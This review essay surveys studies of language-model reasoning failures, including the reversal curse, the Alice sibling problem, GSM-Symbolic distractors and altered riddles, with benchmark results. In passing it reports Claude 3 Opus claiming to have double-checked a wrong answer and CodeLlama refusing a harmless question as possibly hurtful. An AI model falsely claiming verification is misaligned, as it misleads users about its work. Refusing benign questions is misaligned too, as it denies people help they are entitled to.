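Nanda objected in 2023 that training on both orders sidesteps the question of whether a model can infer one from the other. By this standard, reverse training and blank filling avoid the problem, because both train the model to predict A from B. The identity bridge and the JEPA design come much closer to solving it.

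Coda-Forno and colleagues provided the best evidence for Nanda's view. They compared BERT, which fills in blanks, with a method that trains ordinary left-to-right models on each sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence. The model reads "[blank] is B" and then must write "A is B". BERT correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about the invented celebrities, and a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters trained by the second method correctly answered 45.0%. Accuracy fell to zero when A was never among the words to predict, and the network appeared to store the two directions of a fact separately.

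In two further experiments, what a model learned to produce depended closely on what it had practiced predicting. In the first, a blank-filling model trained from scratch did not reliably reverse facts when only A was ever hidden. It needed practice at predicting both A and B. In the second, the model saw B in every sentence and used it thousands of times to predict A, but the researchers never hid B. When they then asked for B in the original order, accuracy was 0%. Coda-Forno and colleagues pointed out that companies often fine-tune their assistants only on the answers in a conversation, not the questions, which could have the same effect on facts in the questions.

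The models had nevertheless learned more than a loose association between two names. A model trained on sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" that merely linked the two words would also complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The trained models never did this, and produced the first word only where the relation required it. Coda-Forno and colleagues conceded that this could be called real generalization in terms of behavior, and that the number of entries in memory is then a question of implementation.

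That concession matters because the critics' argument was about what models can do. A remedy that let a model correctly reverse every reversible fact, and no others, would meet their objection however the network stores the facts. Separate entries matter if they make the ability fragile, for example if it fails for facts that the model learned in some other way. The study cannot settle whether they do, because its pretrained models were small, its distance measurements were averaged over only 20 facts, and it tested the two methods on different models.

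The identity bridge also limits what can be concluded from the experiment in which A was never a target. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" makes Alice a word to predict but does not contain Bob's name. A model may therefore need practice at producing A, but not at producing it *from B*. Jeon and colleagues' results suggest the same, since a blank-filling model applies what it learned from one arrangement of the words to another that it never saw.

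Unlike writing out reversed facts by hand, reverse training and blank filling need no list of which relations are reversible. The software applies them to any text, and the model has to learn which ordinary questions the extra training helps to answer. So the curse is not a fixed limit of neural networks, or even of transformers, and removing it has not required the explicit symbols that Marcus favored. The studies support him on a narrower point, because the failure persisted in every comparison under plain next-token training, and Golovneva and colleagues judged from their simplest task that scaling alone was unlikely to fix it.

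None of these studies reports that a frontier developer trains its released models with one of the remedies. Golovneva and colleagues worked at Meta, and two of the three researchers on Coda-Forno's study worked at Google DeepMind, so at least two large developers had the expertise. Companies disclose little about their training, so a developer could be using reversed text or blank filling without outsiders knowing.

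## 2024 to 2026: the question about Alice's brothers and sisters

The reversal curse affects facts stored in a model's weights, but even a small GPT-3 model could reverse a statement in its prompt. The other result that critics cited against scaling comes from a question that contains all the information needed to answer it: "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters ..." His sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1, whatever the value of N.

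In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) reported that most leading models failed this question, which they called the AIW problem. They worked mainly at LAION, an open AI research organization, and at the Jülich Supercomputing Center in Germany. They drew on mathematics competitions for children aged seven to ten to find simple tasks that might expose weaknesses in models. They expected leading models to have no trouble with such an easy question, but most models failed the first version, which gave Alice four brothers and one sister.

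The journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), covers newer models and draws a narrower conclusion. Its title replaces the "complete reasoning breakdown" of the 2024 subtitle with "generalization deficits", meaning that a model can solve a problem in one form and fail at it in another.

Both versions describe the question as easy for adults and arguably for children, but neither gives scores for people. Helmholtz's *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown* (2024), written for the public by the research association that includes the Jülich center, states that most primary school children can follow the logic. That is plausible, but the comparison with people depends on the reader's own sense of how hard the question is.

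### Four sets of numbers

The researchers tested every model on four versions of the question:

| Variation | Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

These structure-preserving variations change the numbers and whether the brothers or the sisters come first, but the steps to the solution stay the same. A model that has worked out those steps should do about equally well on all four. The researchers also chose numbers that make lucky answers unlikely. Variation 3 is the only one where a single operation on the two numbers gives the right answer (4 + 1 = 5).

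Each question came with one of several instructions. The standard prompt asked for a solution and a final answer in a fixed format. The thinking prompt also told the model to think carefully and check its solution for mistakes, and a variant added the words "step by step". The restricted prompt allowed the model to write only the answer. For each combination of model, variation and prompt, the researchers ran at least 30 trials, and for some tests 60. They calculated the correct response rate, the share of trials with the right answer.

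The standard error of a rate p measured over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is at most about 0.09 for 30 trials and 0.06 for 60, so chance can't explain a rate near 0 on one variation and near 1 on another.

Such a jump may still reflect a fairly small difference in the model's probabilities. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most probable token almost every time. This setting raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a model that prefers one of two tokens by 60% to 40% will pick it about 98% of the time. The researchers reported that other settings did not change the main pattern.

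### The results of 2024

Most models had correct response rates well below 0.4, and many never answered correctly. Only GPT-4o (0.589), Claude 3 Opus (0.507) and GPT-4 (0.480) did clearly better. These figures are averages over the standard and thinking prompts, from the main text of the journal version. Averages in its supplement also include the restricted prompt, and are 0.65 for GPT-4o, 0.43 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.37 for GPT-4.

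Nezhurina and colleagues estimated that a model could be right about one time in ten by guessing a low number, so a success rate of 0.1 or less is no evidence of reasoning. The weaker models also sometimes reached the right number through mistakes that cancelled out. The three best models usually gave correct explanations for their correct answers.

The averages don't show how much the rates differed between variations. GPT-4's rate was close to 0 on variation 3 and went up to 1 on variation 4, with a similar pattern across all the prompts. GPT-4 was not simply adding whatever numbers it saw, because adding the two numbers in variation 3 would have given the right answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also did very well on some variations and very badly on others.

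Scores on standard tests did not predict these results. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B scored 93% and Claude 3 Sonnet 92.3%, but their averages on the Alice problem, including the restricted prompt, were 0.05 and 0.01. The older Llama 2 70B scored only 56.8% on GSM8K but averaged 0.30 on the Alice problem. Cohere's Command R+ scored 70.7% on GSM8K and never solved the Alice problem.

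Larger models did better on the Alice problem, whereas GPT-3's results on reversed facts did not improve with size. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 (8 to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion), the larger models had higher correct response rates, while most models with fewer than 8 billion parameters stayed near zero. Averaged over three versions of the problem, GPT-4o scored above 0.3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini below 0.1. The low scores of 2024 are therefore weaker evidence against scaling than the reversal curse is.

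The differences between variations are better evidence, because they appeared in the largest models too. But a model's results can't differ between variations if it fails or solves all of them, and some unevenness is to be expected in a model partway between those extremes.

### Three control questions

A model might fail the Alice problem because it lacks some basic skill, such as adding or understanding what a sister is. To test this, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and changed only the final question:

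| Question | Answer | What a model needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Sisters share the same brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Brothers and sisters are siblings, and the two numbers must be added |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | "She" means that Alice is a girl, and she must be counted with her sisters |

They chose the numbers so that the correct answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2, and ran 60 trials per variation. Models that had scored close to zero on the original question did well on all three controls, and the large differences between variations mostly disappeared.

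The first control rules out a complete inability to handle family relations, and the second rules out trouble with choosing and carrying out a sum. The third is the most informative because it requires the same addition as the Alice problem and has the same answer. A model that counts the girls correctly has read the numbers, identified Alice as a girl and added one.

The researchers concluded that the models do not recognize the structure the four variations share. The controls also support a more specific diagnosis, that the models fail to see that Alice herself is one of her brother's sisters. The original question requires this step, and none of the controls tests it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly describes the difficulty as trouble shifting from Alice's viewpoint to her brother's, and discusses it together with the reversal curse. This account fits the controls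 but does not explain why GPT-4 could make the shift when Alice had one sister but not when she had four. The link to the reversal curse is also loose, since the Alice question does not require the model to retrieve any fact from its weights.

### What the wrong answers looked like

In variation 3, where Alice has four sisters, the most common answer from the better models was 4, which leaves out Alice herself. Even GPT-4o gave this answer more often than the correct one, so taking its majority answer over many attempts would not have helped.

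In one response, Claude 3 Opus wrote that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters and concluded that he has as many sisters as she does. It added that it had double-checked the reasoning and found no mistakes. Llama 3 70B called another version of the question a classic lateral thinking puzzle and concluded that Alice's one sister was Alice herself.

Some of the explanations had little to do with the question. Command R+ discussed whether the siblings might identify as non-binary. CodeLlama 70B refused to answer on the grounds that the question could harm a person with Down syndrome, which the question does not mention.

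Nezhurina and colleagues told models to look for mistakes and revise their answers. The models readily agreed but mostly failed to find the error. Most models also failed when the question used letters instead of numbers and the answer was a formula such as M + 1. Showing them solved examples with numbers did not help with the letter version. When 60 was added to every number, so that Alice had 63 brothers and 66 sisters, the share of correct answers still differed widely between variations of the question, and most models did worse on average.

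When the researchers added the statement that Alice is female, which the word "she" already implies, average correct response rates rose. Some of the failures therefore probably came from models not using Alice's sex when counting, even though they could use it when asked for the number of girls. Results were still uneven after the change, with GPT-4o scoring close to 1 on variations 2 and 4 but much lower on variations 1 and 3.

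### Half-siblings and other ambiguities

The question does not state that all the children have the same parents, though the researchers assumed they do. If Alice's brother is a half-brother, he and Alice may each have sisters the other does not. A careful reader could reply that the question does not give enough information.

This ambiguity does not justify the usual wrong answer, M. Alice is her brother's sister on any of these readings, so for him to have only M sisters, at least one of hers must not be his. Claude 3 Opus's answer was based on all of her sisters also being his, which would make the correct answer M + 1. Ambiguity also can't explain why GPT-4 failed one variation and solved another, because the family could include half-siblings in both.

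The researchers addressed the objection with a version about friends. Alice has some male friends and some female friends, and the question asks how many female friends one of the male friends has. The prompt adds that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The answer is again the number of Alice's female friends plus Alice. Rates still varied widely between sets of numbers, which is good evidence that unclear family relations were not the main cause.

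### A harder question about cousins

The researchers also wrote a longer problem, AIW+, which asks how many cousins Alice's sister has. In the first variation, Alice has one sister and one brother, so there are three children in her family. The prompt then describes both sides of the family:

- Her mother has two brothers and a sister. The sister has no children, and has six nephews and nieces in total.
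- Her father has two sisters and a brother. The brother has five nephews and nieces in total, and also has two sons.

The aunt's six nephews and nieces include Alice and her two siblings. The other 6 − 3 = 3 are children of the mother's brothers, and they are Alice's cousins on her mother's side. The uncle's five nephews and nieces also include Alice and her siblings, which leaves two children of the father's sisters. The uncle's own two sons are Alice's cousins too, but they are not among his nephews, so the father's side has 5 − 3 + 2 = 4 cousins. Alice has 3 + 4 = 7 cousins in total.

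The best models of early 2024 did much worse on this problem than on the original. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all averaged below 0.2 over six variations, and three large open models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, averaged about 0.1 or less. Claude 3 Opus occasionally produced a complete and correct solution. Nezhurina and colleagues thought such solutions could not be accidental, and concluded that the larger models had the ability to reason but that it was "very fragile".

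The cousin problem is weaker evidence that models fail at simple tasks, because it takes several steps. It is also ambiguous in a way the original is not, since an aunt or uncle can have nephews and nieces by marriage. But it shows how quickly accuracy fell when the problem included more relatives. It also provided a harder test for newer models, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved every variation almost every time.

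### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the contamination hypothesis

The researchers published the original question in May 2024. In June Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered correctly in every trial on three of the four variations but failed on variation 1. It did about as well when the researchers replaced Alice with Bob and adapted the question to fit. No earlier model they had tested had done nearly as well.

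They suspected contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the question or close copies of it. To check, they used an extended version that was not public when Anthropic released the model. In one variation, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, and Bob has one brother. The task is to work out how many brothers Alice has, which is 2 (Bob and his brother). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of correct answers fell sharply on this version and again differed between variations.

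Nezhurina and colleagues then tested whether contamination could produce such a pattern. They took Llama 3.1 8B, which scored close to zero on the original question, and fine-tuned it on many instances of it mixed with ordinary instructions. Its rates of correct answers rose close to 1 on most variations of the original and on the version with Bob's name alone. It still did poorly on the extended version with both Alice and Bob.

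This experiment shows that training on one form of the question can produce high scores without teaching a model to solve a slightly different form. It does not show that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the question. Only a few weeks passed between the two releases, so the question would have had to enter the data late in training. Similar puzzles may already have been in the data.

The other models the researchers compared also scored lower on the extended version. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, could not have been trained on the original question, because Anthropic released the model in March 2024, before the question was public. Claude 3 Opus had low rates on the extended version throughout. The extended version may be harder for models because it requires them to keep track of two named people, though it does not require them to work out anyone's sex from a pronoun. Only Claude 3.5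 Sonnet fell from a nearly perfect score. Contamination is a plausible explanation for that drop, but not the only one.

Whatever happened with this model, the fine-tuning result limits what anyone can infer from a high score on a published question. Fine-tuning took a model with 8 billion parameters from almost complete failure to near success without making it much better at solving related questions.

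### Reasoning models

For their tests of reasoning models, the researchers dropped the original and extended questions, which these models might have seen in training. They used the version about friends with six sets of numbers. The table compares the results with scores on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends question |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.890 | 0.698 |
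| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.973 | 0.588 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 0.945 | 0.537 |
| o1-mini | 0.900 | 0.529 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 0.891 | 0.150 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 0.928 | 0.107 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 0.900 | 0.070 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.943 | 0.003 |

The "distilled" models are smaller ones that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger models. All eight models did well at competition mathematics, but only four answered more than half of the trials about Alice's friends correctly. Even DeepSeek-R1's rate of correct answers varied widely with the numbers in the question.

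The reasoning models still did much better than conventional ones. Averaged over the questions about friends and cousins and a third about colleagues, most of the larger reasoning models scored between 0.3 and 0.6. The largest conventional models, including DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek built R1, scored well below 0.2. R1's improvement over V3 came from further training and longer reasoning, not a larger network.

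The result for s1.1-32B suggests that a small amount of this further training can be enough. Its developers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, none of them related to the Alice problem, and it then did better than R1 on the friends question. So few examples probably led the model to write out steps it could already carry out, rather than teaching it to count friends. This fits the researchers' view that the ability was present but unreliable.

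R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B is the same size and also comes from the Qwen 2.5 family, but it almost never answered correctly. Two much smaller models from the same developer did better. A rate this close to zero looks more like one consistent misreading of the question than general weakness, though the researchers did not explain the result. A high score on MATH-500 does not guarantee a good result on the friends question. But this one result is weaker evidence about reasoning models as a group than its contrast with 0.943 suggests.

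OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, each averaging above 0.7 over the three questions. The main text of the journal version describes their fluctuations as weak. Both models handled the cousin problem reliably, but results in the supplement show they had trouble with the question about colleagues.

In that question, Alice has three male and M female colleagues, and everyone in her circle is a colleague of everyone else. Bob has two female colleagues and one male colleague, and the people in his circle are also all colleagues of one another. Matilda belongs to both circles, and the question asks how many female colleagues she has. If M is 6, Matilda's female colleagues are Alice and the five other women in Alice's circle, plus one other woman in Bob's circle, so the answer is 6 + 1 = 7.

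Only the value of M changes between the six variations. o3-mini was right in more than 90% of trials when Alice had one female colleague, but in less than 10% when she had six. The same change lowered o1-preview's rate from above 80% to below 60%. This is the study's clearest case of a large difference caused by changing only the numbers, since the original four variations also changed the order of brothers and sisters.

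### What four or six variations can show

Nezhurina and colleagues named the lack of diversity in their questions as a key limitation. Running a question 60 times measures precisely how often a model answers it correctly, but not how well the model does on other questions. The original problem has only four variations, too few to find out what makes some of them harder.

In several of the reported cases, models did worse when there were more women or girls to count. GPT-4 solved the variation with one sister but failed the one with four. When the question stated that Alice is female, GPT-4o did well with one or two sisters but badly with four or six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed only with six. On the question about colleagues, o1-preview and o3-mini did well when Alice had one female colleague but worse when she had six.

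The pattern could have several causes, because in the original four variations the families with fewer sisters also have more brothers than sisters and a smaller correct answer. Larger numbers alone do not seem to be a problem, since the models counted the girls in nearly the same families without trouble. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing every combination of N and M from 1 to 7, which would take only 49 questions.

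The four variations are equally hard for a person who sees that the answer is M + 1, but they may not be for a model that sometimes adds one and sometimes just repeats M. The results show that the better models did not consistently use the right method, but a handful of questions can't show how often such models would fail across ordinary problems. GPT-4o had a spread of only 0.07 on GSM-Symbolic, a larger test that varies school mathematics problems in a similar way, compared with 0.67 on the Alice problem. The researchers suspected that contamination had hidden the weakness on GSM-Symbolic.

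Closed training data make such disputes hard to settle. The researchers count a closed model's failure as a generalization deficit and note that they cannot rule out contamination when one succeeds. Both statements are reasonable, but together they mean that no closed model could fully pass a test whose questions were public before its release.

The question about colleagues partly avoids this problem for o1-preview. The researchers wrote it only after seeing the model solve the cousin problem, so the question itself could not have been in its training data. The model's rate fell below 0.8 but stayed far above the rates of conventional models, which is good evidence that its lead did not come from memorizing published versions.

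### Models of late 2025 and 2026

The newest closed model in the journal version is o3-mini, which OpenAI released on January 31, 2025. A few of the smaller open models are newer, such as OpenThoughts3-7B. No scores on these questions are known for the leading models of late 2025 and 2026. The scores from 2024 are a poor guide to current models, since by the end of that year o1-preview was already solving the original, extended and cousin problems with success rates close to 1.

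Later papers still cite the Alice problem without updating the results. "Comprehension Without Competence" cites the failures of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. "Large Language Model Reasoning Failures," a survey from February 2026, illustrates the problem with the same Claude 3 Opus response, which includes a claim to have double-checked the reasoning.

*From Chains to Graphs* (2026) uses an Alice question to demonstrate a method in which a model writes its reasoning as a network of linked steps. One step counts Alice among her brothers' sisters, which earlier models left out. In this example, Alice has four brothers and three sisters, so the correct answer is 4. A model that wrongly gave the number of brothers would also answer 4, so a correct answer here would be weak evidence of correct reasoning.

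A current model's success on the original four variations would be just as hard to interpret, because they have been online since 2024. A more informative test would use new, unpublished questions with many more sets of numbers.

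## 2024 to 2026: reworded school mathematics and altered riddles

By October 2024, researchers at Apple had built a larger test of this kind from ordinary school mathematics, with 50 sets of names and numbers for each question. People still cite it as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, mostly because a second experiment found that adding a single irrelevant fact sharply lowered the models' scores. Other researchers altered famous riddles so that the well-known answer became wrong.

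### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and used a program to fill in new values. In one of the original problems, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube holds 62 − 48 = 14 balls. The researchers tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

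Most models did worse on the new versions, but the best models' scores hardly changed. GPT-4o solved 95.0% of the original questions and 94.9% of the new ones. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Gemma scored 88.6% when only the names changed and 83.1% when only the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, as one explanation for the drops.

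They also found it striking that scores varied between sets of 100 questions even when only the names differed, which they would not expect from a pupil who understood the mathematics. Gemma's scores on these sets had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. A pupil who made random slips on 11.4% of the questions would have a standard deviation of √(0.886 × 0.114 / 100), or 3.2 points. Such a pupil would also solve some versions of a question and fail others, as Gemma did.

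*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using a statistical analysis that accounted for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change between the original questions and the new versions. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, including one that asked for a short computer program.

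Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep them close to the originals. In the question about Sophie, for example, the original total was 62 and the answer was 14, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the answer from between 85 and 200. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, about half of the remaining significant effects disappeared, so some of the drop came from weakness in arithmetic. With only 100 original questions, a test can easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the other 12 models may have had one too. But the evidence for a general failure on reworded questions is weak, and the scores of the leading models of 2024 barely dropped.

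Models made more mistakes on longer questions. In one question, the model must find the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. In the hardest version, the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes and any bill above $10 gets a 25% discount, so the answer is (6 + 7.50 + 10.50) × 0.75 = $18. With two such additions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%. Any solver has more chances to make a mistake on a longer problem, so this result is better evidence of how reliable the models are at each step than of how they reason.

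### The distractor test

In their best-known experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a distractor clause, a statement that should not change the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. Asked for the total, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and Meta's much weaker Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

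| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Distractor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, 65.7 points. Reasoning models were not immune, since o1-mini lost 29.1 points and o1-preview 17.5.

The researchers then put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the distractor. Phi-3-medium and Llama 3 8B improved by only about one percentage point. Two weaker models improved much more. Gemma 2B rose from 4.7% to 48.3%, although it could solve only 12.1% of ordinary GSM8K questions. It probably got the right answers by pattern matching, copying the steps from the solved examples.

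Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to true logical reasoning. They hypothesized that a model reproduces steps from its training data, where nearly every number in a word problem matters. In those problems, a remark about some of the items usually calls for subtraction, and the word "discount" for multiplication. This explains the kiwi answer well, but so does the hypothesis that the models treated the remark as a hint about what the questioner wanted.

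### The 2026 re-test

Ben Sturgeon (2026), in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, tested this second explanation. Apple had never released the questions with distractors, so he had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones in the style of the three published examples. This produced 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then classified each added statement as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classified only 117 of them as irrelevant.

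In March 2026 he ran GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the questions. With all the distractors included, the drop was almost as large as the original one. With only the 117, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no drop. He used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its recovery must come from the choice of distractors rather than from two years of progress.

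Sturgeon concluded that the models were making a reasonable inference. People seldom mention a fact in a question unless it matters, so a solver who reads that some of the fruit is unusually small may assume that the small fruit shouldn't be counted. One rejected distractor stated that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers." Anyone adding up the player's points would have to guess whether the total already included the correction.

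It is harder to justify rejecting some other distractors as ambiguous. One mentioned that an item had cost €12 the month before, and another that last season's bags had held 8 kilograms. Most readers would ignore both. One distractor that passed mentioned unpaid days Luis had taken off in February, which is irrelevant for much the same reason, since the question concerned a later period.

A weakness of this method is that the auditor was itself a language model. If the same statements mislead GPT-5.5 and the tested models, GPT-5.5 will label those statements relevant or ambiguous, and the filter will remove the questions that expose the models' weakness. Claude Opus, as a second auditor, accepted 36% of the distractors, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops remained indistinguishable from zero with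 either auditor's selection, which is reassuring, but both auditors were language models. A better check would be to give all 945 questions to people and see which distractors change their answers.

The number of questions is also small. For a model that solves about 95% of 117 questions, the standard error is about two points, so the test could miss a real drop of three or four points, but not one of 32. Since the original questions are unavailable, nobody outside Apple can count the ambiguous ones. The kiwi question is a doubtful case for Sturgeon's reading. The inference he describes explains why a model would subtract five, but a careful pupil would still answer 190.

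Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided having to judge relevance by generating problems from graphs that specify which quantities depend on which. They therefore knew that the quantities they added did not affect the answer. The additions still significantly affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic, so ambiguity about relevance does not explain every failure with distractors. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust, even on problems unlike those in training, so the weakness does not appear to be inherent in the network's design.

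These studies largely undermine the claim that a model cannot reason if a single irrelevant fact misleads it. GPT-4o could solve the problems and ignore plainly irrelevant statements. It still tended to use every number in the question, which is a real fault when one of them is irrelevant.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a father and son are in a traffic accident and the father dies. The surgeon who is to operate on the boy cries out that he is her son or, in the wording that *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) used to test GPT-3 models, "it is my son!" The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. Chatbot users altered the riddle to state that the surgeon is the boy's father, and models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. Users also altered the puzzle of the farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong two together.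 If the farmer has only a goat, one trip is enough, but some models planned several.

The training objective explains why models tend to give the famous answer to an altered riddle. The original riddle appears on many web pages, nearly always followed by the same solution, so training makes that solution very likely after similar text. The altered riddle shares most of the original's wording, which favors the original solution, and differs in only a word or two. Near-copies with different solutions were rare in the training text, so the model had little training in changing its answer based on such a small difference.

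Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured the effect systematically by taking 30 riddles from the internet and changing a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is that a day has passed. The researchers gave both sets to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered six questions.

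The models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. The people did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the genuine ones. About nine out of ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from reasoning as if the riddle still contained a trick.

To check whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues showed each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The last column gives the share of riddles that it reproduced almost exactly:

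| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. This is good evidence that memory causes many of the errors, and it counts against the hope that a model with more knowledge will automatically do better. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on the altered riddles than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

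Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered ones. A model can therefore remember the original riddles well without repeating the old answers. The study does not show what Google did differently.

The researchers did not turn on extended reasoning for any model, and they asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models therefore answered with little reasoning beforehand. Many users get answers this way, but the study can't show how the same models would do if they reasoned through the text first.

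*The Riddle Riddle* cites the reversal curse as related evidence that models respond to the form of a text. But the two failures involve memory in nearly opposite ways. The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve what a model has learned, whereas a model given an altered riddle retrieves what it has learned too readily, even though the prompt contains everything it needs.

One could argue, as Sturgeon did for distractors, that the models guess what the questioner meant, since someone who types a slightly wrong version of a famous riddle has often just misremembered it. Fascendini and colleagues considered a similar defense, that expecting a trick is statistically rational when nearly every text that looks like a riddle has one. They answered that the models still fail to check whether this particular text contains a trick. That seems right, because "rode out on Monday" has one plain meaning,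 and a model could mention a suspected slip and still answer the question as written.

### Lapses of attention in people

People also answer from familiarity. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It closely resembles the errors with altered riddles, because most of the question fits a well-known story and the listener misses the one word that doesn't.

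The 100 adults in the riddle study rarely made this mistake. They looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered riddles, and their typical mistake was to take a genuine riddle too literally. But the comparison favors them, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard that the horse is called Sunday has no memorized answer to resist, while the models had seen many of the riddles in training. A fairer comparison would give the altered versions, mixed with other questions, to people who know the originals by heart and ask for quick replies.

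A person who slips on the Moses question usually sees the mistake on a second reading, so another comparison is whether time to think also helps models. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and tested both models that reason at length and models that do not. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (48.3%) was smaller.

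Longer reasoning thus removed many of the errors, but models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe as nearly perfect on the original puzzles still failed about 40% of the altered ones. Inattention therefore does not fully explain the failures of 2025. Some of the altered puzzles are tricky in their own right, though. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day "without getting a single fur wet", and the model has to say whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen. The heat rules that out, but a person might still hesitate to conclude that the dog is bald.

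Five small open models also gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points when the prompt included simple instructions, such as not to make assumptions about missing information. The models were evidently able to solve some of the puzzles they had failed with the standard prompt.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, gives the best view of the trend because models have taken it since 2024. In one question, someone puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes, and the model has to say how many whole cubes are left. The realistic answer is zero because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg, though the numbers in the question make it look like an arithmetic problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the test in *SimpleBench* as having 213 questions with six options each. A model answers every question five times and is prompted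 to reason step by step and choose the most realistic answer.

The earlier scores below come from SimpleBench's own site, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. The score for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from a June 2026 newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. The latest scores come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on September 8, 2026 by the software company Tabbit.

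| Solver | Score |
|---|---|
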